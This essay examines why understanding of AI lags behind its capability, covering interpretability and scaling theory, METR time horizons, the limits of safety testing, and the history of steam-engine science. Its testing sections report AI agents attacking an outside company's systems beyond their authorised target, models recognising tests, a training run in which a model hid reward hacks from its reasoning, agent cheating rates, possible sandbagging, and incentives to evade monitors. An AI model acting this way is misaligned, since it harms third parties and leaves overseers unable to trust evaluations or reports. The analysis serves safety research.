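# Institutional Pressure, Catastrophe and the Gap Between AI Capability and Understanding

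## What is the gap between what AI can do and what is understood about it?

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are artificial neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by programmers. Their capability, measured by the tasks they complete, has grown very fast, and people's understanding of them has not kept up. Understanding a system here means knowing why it behaves as it does, well enough to predict its behaviour in untested conditions. The gap is the difference between what a system can do and how well people understand it.

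Developers admit that the gap exists. *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, reports that every leading laboratory now has a team whose job is to work out what its own AI is doing (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The ordinary demands of regulators, markets and universities might be enough to make people close the gap, or doing so might take a failure too visible to ignore.

### Why access to the weights explains so little

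A neural network takes in numbers, such as codes for the words of a sentence, passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic, and outputs other numbers. The network's weights, which are numbers adjusted during training, determine what the arithmetic does. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes training in terms of four ingredients: an architecture, which fixes the layout of the arithmetic; a dataset; a task, expressed as a "loss" that measures how wrong the outputs are; and a learning rule that changes the weights.

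For a language model, the task is to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a stretch of text. The weights start as random numbers, so the first predictions are worthless. After each batch of text, the computer works out the gradient, which gives for every weight how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The learning rule then moves every weight a small step the other way:

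new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

As Simon and colleagues point out, nothing in this process is hidden. Researchers can record every weight, intermediate value and step of training, which is more than biologists or economists can do with the systems they study. Networks are hard to understand because they are complex. The learning rule reduces the loss but doesn't specify which internal procedure the network will use. As an example, Simon and colleagues suggest trying to write a formula that tells dogs from cats given the pixels of a photograph. Engineers turned to training because such formulas are so hard to write. A network that has learned the task holds such a formula in its weights, but the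 weights aren't labeled to show what they do.

Anyone with a network's weights can compute its response to a particular input, but only by running it on that input, and nobody can run it on every situation it will meet. Alex Mallen of the safety group Redwood Research told VandeHei and Allen that developers do not really design a model's specific behaviours: "you're sort of growing it."

### Four levels of understanding

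Test results are the shallowest kind of knowledge about a network. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested the 2025 model GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These figures are accurate and useful, but they don't show what distinguishes the tasks GPT-5 always solves from the ones it never does, so they are a poor guide to how it will do on a new task of the same length.

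Such records are plentiful in 2026, but they are becoming expensive to extend. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates the cost of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each task would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the design work.

An empirical law is a regularity that researchers find by measurement and can extend to new cases without knowing its cause. The main examples in AI are neural scaling laws. Within a family of similar networks, the final loss follows a power law in the amount of data, the size of the network and the computation used in training. Each doubling of the data, for example, cuts the reducible part of the loss by about the same proportion. These laws are well established, and developers use them to plan large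 training runs. But Simon and colleagues write that "we still do not know" why the laws hold or what sets the steepness of the curve. The laws also forecast average loss over a large amount of text, which is not the same as forecasting what a model will be able or inclined to do.

The next level is a mechanism inside the model, which interpretability research tries to find. The natural place to look is the individual neuron, a unit that computes one number, its activation, and "fires" when that number is large. For several years, most of the field thought this approach was hopeless. Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models, concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding because many of them respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that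 a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field, Cammarata included, misread its own evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find the example that introduced superposition. Preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They suggest that roughly 90% of these have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the new view a working hypothesis and concedes that the percentages depend on the threshold for what counts as one job.

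More systematic work followed within weeks. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does, and had another model use it to predict whether the neuron would fire on a given passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time, but the comparison was with random text, which is a fairly easy test.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model makes the name "John" more likely in the output when the text concerns either John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to have two unrelated functions if one studies only its inputs, but its effect on the output is the same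 both times. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model recall a fact incorrectly usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

This is real progress on understanding the parts of a model, but understanding the whole is still difficult. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted how many neurons a model must keep active on each token for its predictions to stay almost unchanged. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A person cannot yet use an explanation with 286,000 pieces per token, even if every piece is legible.

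The practical results are mixed too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in models given extra training, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that the field's founders hoped to anticipate problems in models that do not exist yet. Describing the neurons of a finished model does not achieve this, and nobody outside the leading laboratories knows how well the methods work on their unpublished systems.

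The deepest level of understanding is a theory that predicts untested cases from causes. The best example so far is *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026), which aims to explain how steeply a language model's loss falls as its training data grows.

1. Words far apart in a text have weaker statistical links than words close together. The strength of the link falls with the distance n as n to the power −β, where β is a property of the text.
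2. A model can learn a link only if it stands out from chance coincidences in the training data, and that noise shrinks as one over the square root of P, the number of training tokens. So the furthest distance over which the model can use context grows as P to the power 1/(2β).
3. More context makes the next token less uncertain. The uncertainty that context can remove shrinks as n to the power −γ, where γ is a second property of the text. Put the distance from step 2 in place of n, and the loss falls towards its floor with an exponent of γ/(2β).

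The formula has no adjustable constants. Cagnetta and colleagues trained small models of the GPT-2 and LLaMA types on simple children's-style stories and on Wikipedia articles, and the measured curves closely matched the prediction. The derivation assumes that a network learns to use the context within its reach faster than that reach grows, an assumption they expect to fail for shallow networks. It covers only the case where the amount of data limits performance. Counting γ directly is infeasible, so they estimate it from the losses of a large, well-trained model, which means that one input to the theory comes from a neural network. The estimates agreed across three kinds of model, which supports treating γ as a property of the text. The theory predicts only one number and was tested only on small models, yet it is about the furthest that theory of this kind has reached with language.

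### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues think results like this one are early pieces of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. It would be a mathematical account of how networks change during training, built from first principles and checked by experiment. They offer five lines of evidence that this theory is emerging.

- Some simplified networks have exact solutions. If researchers strip out the nonlinear steps, they can solve the equations of training, and the solutions show the network picking up the strongest patterns in the data first. Real networks often learn in a similar order, simple functions before complex ones.
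- Very large networks become simpler in the limit. With infinitely many neurons per layer, the mathematics can follow the population and ignore individuals. It also reveals two regimes: in one the network's internal representations barely change during training, and in the other they adapt to the data.
- Simple laws describe some bulk quantities. Besides the scaling laws, there is the "edge of stability": in the plainest form of training, the sharpness of the loss surface climbs to about 2 divided by the learning rate and then hovers there.
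- Theorists have begun to explain the settings that engineers must choose, such as the learning rate. One result shows how to rescale a network so that the best learning rate for a small model stays close to best for a large one.
- Different systems converge on similar solutions. Image generators with different architectures, given the same random noise to start from, produce nearly identical pictures.

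The learning-rate result probably matters most, because engineers can tune a small model and carry the setting over to a large one. But it is an exception, and Simon and colleagues concede that practitioners still train networks by methods found largely by trial and error, and that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning." They add that the mysteries are arguably deeper now than one or two decades ago.

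Simon and colleagues defend the search for such a theory against the objection that capable people have tried for decades and failed. They argue that the systems worth explaining are recent, that the field now draws in physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists, and that major sciences usually take decades to form. This is a fair defence of the programme's prospects, but it is less help in predicting whether an AI agent will break a rule next month. They also say that learning mechanics would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They compare it to physics and interpretability to biology, and put the study of a model's goals and personality at a third level, closer to psychology. It is unclear whether safety requires all three levels, but none yet provides a reliable way to predict how a model will behave in new conditions.

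### The pace of capability

METR's standard measure of capability is the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has AI models attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to each model's chance of success against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the work, not the model's speed, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a professional two hours.

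In March 2025 the best model had a horizon (the length of task it could complete) of about 50 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that progress was still fast and had become harder to measure. The leading models' horizon on METR's original chart doubled every four months, or eightfold in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The November update added much longer tasks and found some abilities still growing exponentially.

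The exact time horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data with the uncertainty in the human times included. It found that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so a jump across that range means little. Beyond 30 minutes, tasks get steadily harder as they get longer, and the growth since March 2025 has been in this range.

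The more serious doubt is about what the tasks leave out. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's own update supports this doubt. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, because reinforcement learning works best there. A computer can't check the choice of a new research direction in this way, and research into why networks behave as they do involves many such choices. So rising capability may not close the gap by itself, although Simon and colleagues expect breakthroughs in theory to come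 from scientists working with AI.

AI capability is growing far faster than understanding of it, even if we discount the measured gains generously because real work is messy. On METR's original chart, the length of task that AI models can complete doubled every four months. Simon and colleagues list ten open questions that they expect theorists to be able to settle within a decade.

### Pressure, failure and three possible outcomes

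Institutional pressure means the ordinary demands of regulators, courts, customers, insurers, investors, funders and academic peers. A salient failure is one visible enough to hold public and political attention, whether or not it does great harm. A catastrophe is a salient failure that kills many people or does comparable damage. A salient failure well short of a catastrophe occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents working on a coding test attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face.

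Any of these might lead to new rules, new safety practices or new understanding, and the difference matters. Rules include laws, standards and duties to report. Safety practices are how developers test, monitor, secure or restrict their systems. VandeHei and Allen report one change in practice after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI slowed its most advanced training while it put stronger security in place. New understanding would be, for example, an explanation of what in the agents' training led them to continue an attack that one of them had noted was out of bounds, if that explanation were good enough to predict which other models would do the same.

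A legislature can pass a law about a technology that no one can explain, and a company can restrict a behaviour without learning what caused it. Yet people often treat such rules and precautions as evidence of understanding. Whether institutional pressure or a catastrophe would also lead to an explanation depends partly on who would pay for the research. Pressure might produce new understanding of AI before a catastrophe does, or both may be unlikely to produce much beyond rules and precautions.

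## Can AI be made safe by testing, without a theory?

If testing alone can make AI safe, safety doesn't require a theory of neural networks, and neither institutional pressure nor a catastrophe would give people much reason to develop one. Regulators could require tests, developers could run them, and the gap in understanding could remain without doing much harm, as is already the case with many technologies.

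### The case for doing without theory

Medicine is the usual example. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration requires evidence from trials that a drug works and is acceptably safe, but not an explanation of how it works. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for more than half a century, and pharmacologists still argue about how it works.

Engineers use safety margins to allow for what they don't know. If a beam will carry at most ten tonnes, they build it to hold thirty, and the surplus covers any mistakes they have made about the steel or the welds.

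AI itself may be the best example of progress without theory. Machine learning reached its present capability with essentially no theory of how a network's internal structure determines its behaviour on new inputs, so the trial-and-error methods that make today's models do roughly what people want may keep working on later ones. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) state this argument fairly in *You Are What You Eat*, though they reject the conclusion that experiment is enough. The argument's weak point is that trial and error can deliver safety only where mistakes do little enough harm to be repeated, as when a developer who guesses wrong about capability loses a training run and tries again.

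A more pessimistic argument for relying on tests is that no adequate theory is coming. Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, an essay by the policy writer Dean W. Ball, compares neural networks to markets and evolution, which produce order that nobody designed. Ball borrows the scientist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if running it is the quickest way to find out what it will do. Wolfram suspects that networks owe their power to such processes, and that making a network understandable would therefore weaken it. Ball still expects networks to become "fairly predictable, maybe even very predictable", but never perfectly so.

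Part of the essay is dated because it relies on the belief that single neurons mix unrelated concepts, which the neuron studies of late 2026 put in doubt. The argument from irreducibility survives, but it doesn't rule out coarse predictions. Engineers can predict the pressure in a tank of gas from its temperature and volume without following every molecule. Safety may need only a similarly coarse prediction, such as whether an agent will break a rule when it cannot finish a task honestly. Nobody knows yet whether such predictions are possible for neural networks. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that safety may require more understanding than researchers can reach, but they think the concepts already found inside language models are a reason to keep trying.

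### Why untested conditions are the problem

Their main reply to the empiricists is that theory becomes necessary when people push a system far outside its normal conditions. They cite steam engines, which grew more dangerous as pressures rose, and nuclear reactors, which nobody could run safely without nuclear physics. These analogies are weak support, but the paper also contains an argument specific to neural networks.

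Training does not specify which internal procedure a network will use, so two models can get the same score on every familiar input and then behave differently on a new one.

Training may even prefer the wrong solution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues show how with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. Suppose that one solution does what the developers intended but is complex, while another is a simpler shortcut that fits the data slightly worse. Let d be the extra loss per example that the shortcut incurs. Let c be the difference in complexity, which the theory measures with a number called the local learning coefficient. In the idealised case of Bayesian inference with n training examples, the shortcut remains the more probable of the two for as long as

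n / log n < c / d

When c is 10 and d is 0.001, training favors the shortcut until there are about 117,000 examples. If d is ten times smaller, that number rises to about 1.4 million. A tiny d also makes the two solutions very hard to tell apart by testing on familiar inputs, so ordinary tests are least likely to detect the shortcuts that last longest in training.

Real training is not Bayesian inference, and the evidence that the two behave alike comes from experiments such as one on small networks learning a regression task, where training approached a simpler solution first and a more complex one later. Only the simpler solution worked on new data, and the complex one had memorised its examples, so a preference for simplicity is not always harmful. The theory shows that the danger is possible but does not show how common it is.

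### Whether the tested cases resemble later use

A drug trial can succeed even when nobody knows how the drug works, because it meets three conditions. The patients in the trial resemble those who will later take the drug, the drug acts the same way whether or not anyone is studying it, and the harms being tested for are common enough to show up among the volunteers. An AI evaluation, which tests what a model does on chosen tasks, has to meet the same conditions before a clean result is good evidence of safety.

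Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that AI testing lacks a sound basis for judging whether untested cases resemble tested ones. They say crash tests work because a causal theory links the two. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 56 km/h will protect them in a slower one. Safety margins also depend on ordering cases by severity, since a beam that holds thirty tonnes will hold ten. Nobody has found a comparable scale for the situations an AI model encounters, so it is not obvious how to test a model at three times the expected load.

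Their example is a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in the regulator's test happened to contain the word "help" and none of the safe ones did, a model could pass by refusing every request with that word. It could then give bomb-making instructions to a child who asked without using it. Checking every possible input isn't a practical solution. Stanovsky and colleagues point out that even proving that a language model always starts a sentence with a capital letter is NP-complete, meaning it belongs to a class of problems for which nobody has a fast general method.

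But they go too far in concluding that nobody can know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour. If testers draw their cases at random from the same stream of requests the model will later receive, ordinary statistics give a sound estimate of its behaviour without a causal theory. Theory is needed when the stream changes, because someone then has to judge which changes matter. For instance, trials in adults who were not pregnant could not have revealed what thalidomide does to a fetus.

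Developers have started to sample in this way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment on internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. This is about as close to real use as a test can get, though OpenAI's staff are not typical users.

In response to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also built an evaluation to test whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. That is a large improvement on a behaviour that had already caused harm, but the test resembles the last incident, and the next one may look different. Six days after publishing the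 system card, OpenAI expanded its account of the limitations, adding that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Testers can also sample only the conditions they have thought of. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts (Cheng, 2026), gives the example of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

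### Models that can tell they are in a test

Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official emissions test and cut pollution while the test ran. Engineers had written that rule, so other engineers could find it in the code. A neural network could acquire a similar rule in training without anyone writing it.

Models can recognise tests. Nolan reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did so and sometimes told the researchers. The safety lab Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra samples at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more such signs than GPT-6 Astra.

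Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, argues that the earlier model was already highly aware of being tested, sometimes without mentioning it in its reasoning. Mowshowitz concludes that without a change of course, future Astra models will always be aware of being tested. More signs of awareness don't establish that. Mowshowitz's stronger argument is that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which may hide a decline in alignment if tests become more misleading as awareness rises.

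Awareness alone does not invalidate a test, since a model may recognise a test and behave as it would have anyway. The damage depends on how much behaviour changes and how often. Take a bad case, in which a model never breaks a rule when it recognises a test, breaks it at rate p otherwise, and never mistakes real use for a test. If it recognises a share a of the tests, then

measured failure rate = (1 − a) × p

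If the share were 41.1%, the tests would show 59% of the true rate, and a modest safety margin could make up for the error. At 99% they would show only 1% of the true rate, and at 100% they would show none of it, however many tests the developers ran. Apollo's figure counts only visible signs, so the real share may be higher.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) gives a reason why training might produce a model like this. It considers an agent that gains reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose breaking the rule adds G to the expected reward, the monitor catches it with probability q, and the penalty is C. Training then favours the violation whenever G is greater than q × C. An agent that can distinguish safety training from task training can learn to obey the rules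 only during safety training. More training can also make it better at evading the monitor, which lowers q and increases the expected gain from violations.

That is an analysis of incentives and not an observation of a trained model, but Google has published a measurement that fits it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacks, ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Cheng quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

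- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training.
- Features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent.
- The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise tracks the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and undisclosed hacks rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen hacks fall from about 89 to about 80 and reported an improvement.

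This was one small run, and no production model came out of it. In a comparable run without the penalty on the model's reasoning, its talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty was the cause. Google's staff discovered the problem by experiment, without a theory of learning, which gives empiricists some support. But they needed a second measure of hacking that did not rely on the model's own account. There may be no such measure for a model that hides its intentions in both its reasoning and its actions during tests.

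### Failures too rare to observe

Even a perfectly realistic test of an unsuspecting model needs many trials to show that failures are rare. If a model fails each independent trial with probability p, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 in 1,000 and n is 3,000, that chance is just under 5%. So if 3,000 trials produce no failures, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. For large n, the bound is roughly 3/n.

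| Independent trials, no failures | Upper bound on failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | 113,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A rate of 1 in 1,000 is tolerable for clumsy summaries but not for attacks on another company's servers, so it matters how low a rate OpenAI's 0% result can rule out. That depends on the number of trials and how much they differed from one another.

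Test results can easily fail to be independent. The security startup Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat by running each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But repeating a scenario five times mostly provides evidence about that scenario. For predicting behavior in new situations, the sample size is closer to 25, so even a model that never cheated in the tests could still cheat in about one new situation in nine.

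Tests work much better for common failures. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score highly by doing something its developers did not intend, and every model they tested did so at a non-negligible rate in most settings. They also found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increases the rate. Their experiments therefore identified a cause, and developers can use that knowledge without knowing what changes inside the network.

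Two features of AI make its rare failures harder to bound than a drug's rare side effects. First, every copy of a model has the same weights, unlike patients, who differ from one another, so a condition that triggers a failure in one copy may trigger it in thousands on the same day. Second, developers release new versions of models, while a drug's chemical formula stays the same after approval. OpenAI published the system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks apart, and a clean record for one version does not automatically carry over to the next.

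### Which safety claims tests can support

Testing can prove that a model has an ability or that it can fail in a particular way, because one example is enough to show either. Tests can also show that one model cheats less than another on a given kind of task. They can set an upper limit on how often common failures happen in ordinary use, provided that testers sample from real use, repeat the tests for each new version, and have some reason to think that the model behaves the same when it doesn't suspect a test.

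Tests alone can't show that a model will behave well in conditions unlike any already tested, or when it detects no oversight. They also can't rule out a disastrous failure that happens once in ten million uses, unless someone can run about 30 million realistic trials. Claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability are becoming less reliable too, because a model that detects a test could deliberately underperform.

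Developers don't have to make such claims if they restrict what the model does. Stanovsky and colleagues propose human approval for every high-risk decision and, for low-risk uses, clear warnings that failures will happen. This needs no theory and may be enough for many products. But it gives up much of an autonomous agent's value, and the person approving a decision has to be able to judge it. A developer who wants to remove the human from high-risk work needs grounds for trusting the model in untested situations, which more tests of familiar situations can't provide.

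## Did explosions or the price of coal drive the science of steam?

People who want a deeper theory of AI sometimes cite the steam engine as a precedent. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues say that engineers built working steam engines long before anyone had a theory of them, and that accidents at extreme pressures then made thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, necessary. They cite the historian Donald Cardwell for the link with accidents. Leveson (1992) had already made the comparison for software in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*.

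The first lesson is correct. Thomas Savery's steam pump dates from the end of the seventeenth century, and thermodynamics took its modern form only around 1850. The history mostly contradicts the second lesson, which would be encouraging if it were true because it would mean that a run of deaths had produced a fundamental science. The cost of fuel raised the question that thermodynamics answered, while explosions led to separate research on iron, water levels and inspection.

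### Expensive coal in Cornwall

A steam engine burns fuel to boil water, and the steam pushes a piston in a cylinder. In James Watt's engines, the steam then passed into a separate cold vessel, the condenser, where it turned back into water. Mine owners in Cornwall cared a great deal about how much coal their engines burned, because their mines needed constant pumping and coal cost far more there than in the north of England. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) explains that engineers rated pumping engines by their "duty", the pounds of water an engine could lift one foot per bushel of coal. Early in the nineteenth century, Joel Lean began inspecting the engines of the Cornish copper mines. According to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, Lean's main purpose was efficiency, and a general system of safety inspection came only in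 the 1850s.

Cornish engineers improved their engines by trial and error, but some lost years because they had no theory. Arthur Woolf designed an engine that used the same high-pressure steam in two cylinders, one after the other. He believed that steam at 20 pounds per square inch (psi) would expand to 20 times its volume before it fell to atmospheric pressure. The true figure is a little over two. Woolf therefore made the first cylinder much too small, and when the engine failed, he searched for a leak that didn't exist. A later version outperformed Watt's engine, but other Cornish engineers soon overtook it by refining Watt's simpler design.

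The French military engineer Sadi Carnot set out to replace this kind of guesswork. In *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* (1824), he wrote that the theory of steam engines was "very little understood" and that attempts to improve them were "still directed almost by chance." He wanted an engine that needed little fuel. He also remarked in a footnote that the danger of steam engines on ships "has been greatly exaggerated", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that accidents drove the theory.

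### Carnot's limit on efficiency

Carnot compared the engine to a water wheel. Water drives a wheel by falling from a high level to a low one, and Carnot argued that heat drives an engine by falling from a hot body, the furnace, to a cold one, the condenser. Steam only carries the heat. Carnot then imagined an ideal engine that wastes nothing and can run backwards, using work to lift heat from the cold body to the hot one.

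Suppose an engine got more work than Carnot's ideal engine from the same heat falling between the same two temperatures. Part of that work could drive the ideal engine backwards and return all the heat to the furnace. The rest would be work from nothing, which Carnot took to be impossible. So no engine can do more work from the same heat than the ideal one, and the limit depends only on the two temperatures, not on whether the engine runs on steam, air or alcohol vapour.

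Carnot didn't have the modern formula. Macquorn Rankine, who became professor of engineering at Glasgow, put the rule into plain English in 1854. In symbols, where Th is the temperature of the boiler and Tc that of the condenser, both on the absolute scale (degrees Celsius plus 273), it is

maximum efficiency = 1 − Tc/Th

An engine with a boiler at 150°C (423 K) and a condenser at 40°C (313 K) can turn at most 1 − 313/423, or 26%, of its heat into work. Raising the boiler to 180°C raises the limit to 31%, which means up to 19% more work from the same heat. But to boil water at 180°C instead of 150°C, the boiler's pressure has to rise from about 54 psi to about 131 psi above atmospheric pressure. Anyone who wanted to save coal therefore had a reason to want higher pressures.

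Carnot's theory still needed correcting because he had treated heat as a fluid, called caloric, that passes through the engine without loss, as water passes through a wheel. James Joule's experiments in the 1840s showed that work and heat convert into each other at a fixed rate, so an engine must use up some of its heat. Around 1850 Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, found that Carnot and Joule were both partly right, because an engine turns some heat into work and has to discharge the rest to the cold body. Fuel prices probably influenced this step less than the physicists' discomfort with two good ideas that seemed to conflict.

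Although coal was expensive, engineers largely ignored Carnot's book. In 1834 the locomotive engineer Émile Clapeyron restated Carnot's theory in calculus. He used the indicator diagram, a closed curve that a pencil attached to a pressure gauge draws as the engine runs, and showed that the area inside the curve corresponds to the work done. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* concludes that neither Clapeyron nor other engineers saw a practical use for this.

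The first big practical success came in the 1850s with the Pacific Steam Navigation Company, which ran ships along the coast of South America. Fuel was an extreme problem for the company because its coal came by sail on a 19,000-mile round trip. John Elder, a Glasgow engine builder who knew Rankine, revived the two-cylinder engine for the company and surrounded the cylinders with hot steam, probably on Rankine's advice. The company's *Valparaiso* burned 25% less coal than an equivalent ship with single-cylinder engines. Watt had recommended keeping the cylinder hot as early as 1769, but for decades builders insulated it or not as they pleased, because they had no theory for working out how much it mattered.

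A typical ocean steamship before the mid-1860s used five pounds of coal per horsepower per hour. By about 1890 the best engines ran at 160 psi and needed one and a half pounds. Assuming good coal, efficiency rose from about 4% to about 12%, while Carnot's limit for steam at that pressure was roughly 32%. No engine was near that limit, so thermodynamics was useful mainly for showing engineers which changes were worth making. Much of the gain also came from better valves, metal and workmanship.

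### Why boilers burst

The same high pressure strained the boiler. Picture a cylindrical boiler of radius r and length L, with walls of thickness t, divided lengthwise into two halves. Steam at pressure p pushes the halves apart with a force of p × 2r × L. Two strips of metal, each with an area of t × L, hold them together. The stress in the metal, or force per unit of area, is therefore

stress = p × r / t

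*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the typical boiler of a steamboat on the Mississippi and its tributaries as 42 inches across and made of quarter-inch wrought iron. At 110 psi, the highest pressure that US law allowed from 1852, the stress in the plate is 110 × 21 / 0.25, or 9,240 psi. Good wrought-iron plate broke at around 50,000 psi, more than five times that stress, but a seam with a single row of rivets is only about half as strong as the plate, so the boiler's safety margin was below three.

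If rust eats away half the thickness of a plate, the stress there doubles to 18,480 psi. If the water level then drops, the fire heats metal that has no water behind it, and iron near red heat can lose two-thirds of its strength. The plate would then break at about 16,700 psi, so the boiler would burst at its normal working pressure.

This calculation does not use Carnot's theory. To keep a boiler from bursting, an engineer needs to know the pressure, the strength of hot and cold iron, the condition of the plates and rivets, and the water level. Rust was the most common cause of explosions, according to Design World, an engineering magazine. An inspector can't use thermodynamics to tell which boiler is about to fail, but it helps explain why a burst boiler does so much damage, since water far above 100°C flashes into steam when the pressure suddenly drops.

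Careless operation added to the danger. *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005) quotes the historian Richard Hills on an explosion at Greenwich in 1803. The boy trained to run the engine had gone to catch eels, and a labourer stopped the engine without releasing the safety valve. Bartrip reports that British users sometimes put bricks on safety valves to raise the pressure.

If anything, the search for efficiency made boilers harder to keep safe. Raising the temperature from 150°C to 180°C multiplies the pressure in the example above by 2.4, so a boiler of the same width needs walls 2.4 times as thick to keep the stress the same. Alfred Holt, whose steamships entered the China tea trade in the 1860s, had to persuade Britain's Board of Trade that marine engines could run safely at higher pressures.

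### What the explosions taught

In 1824, the year of Carnot's book, the steamboat *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people. The US House of Representatives considered banning high-pressure engines from steamboats. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* recounts that House members had almost no information about engines or boilers, and that the proposal died.

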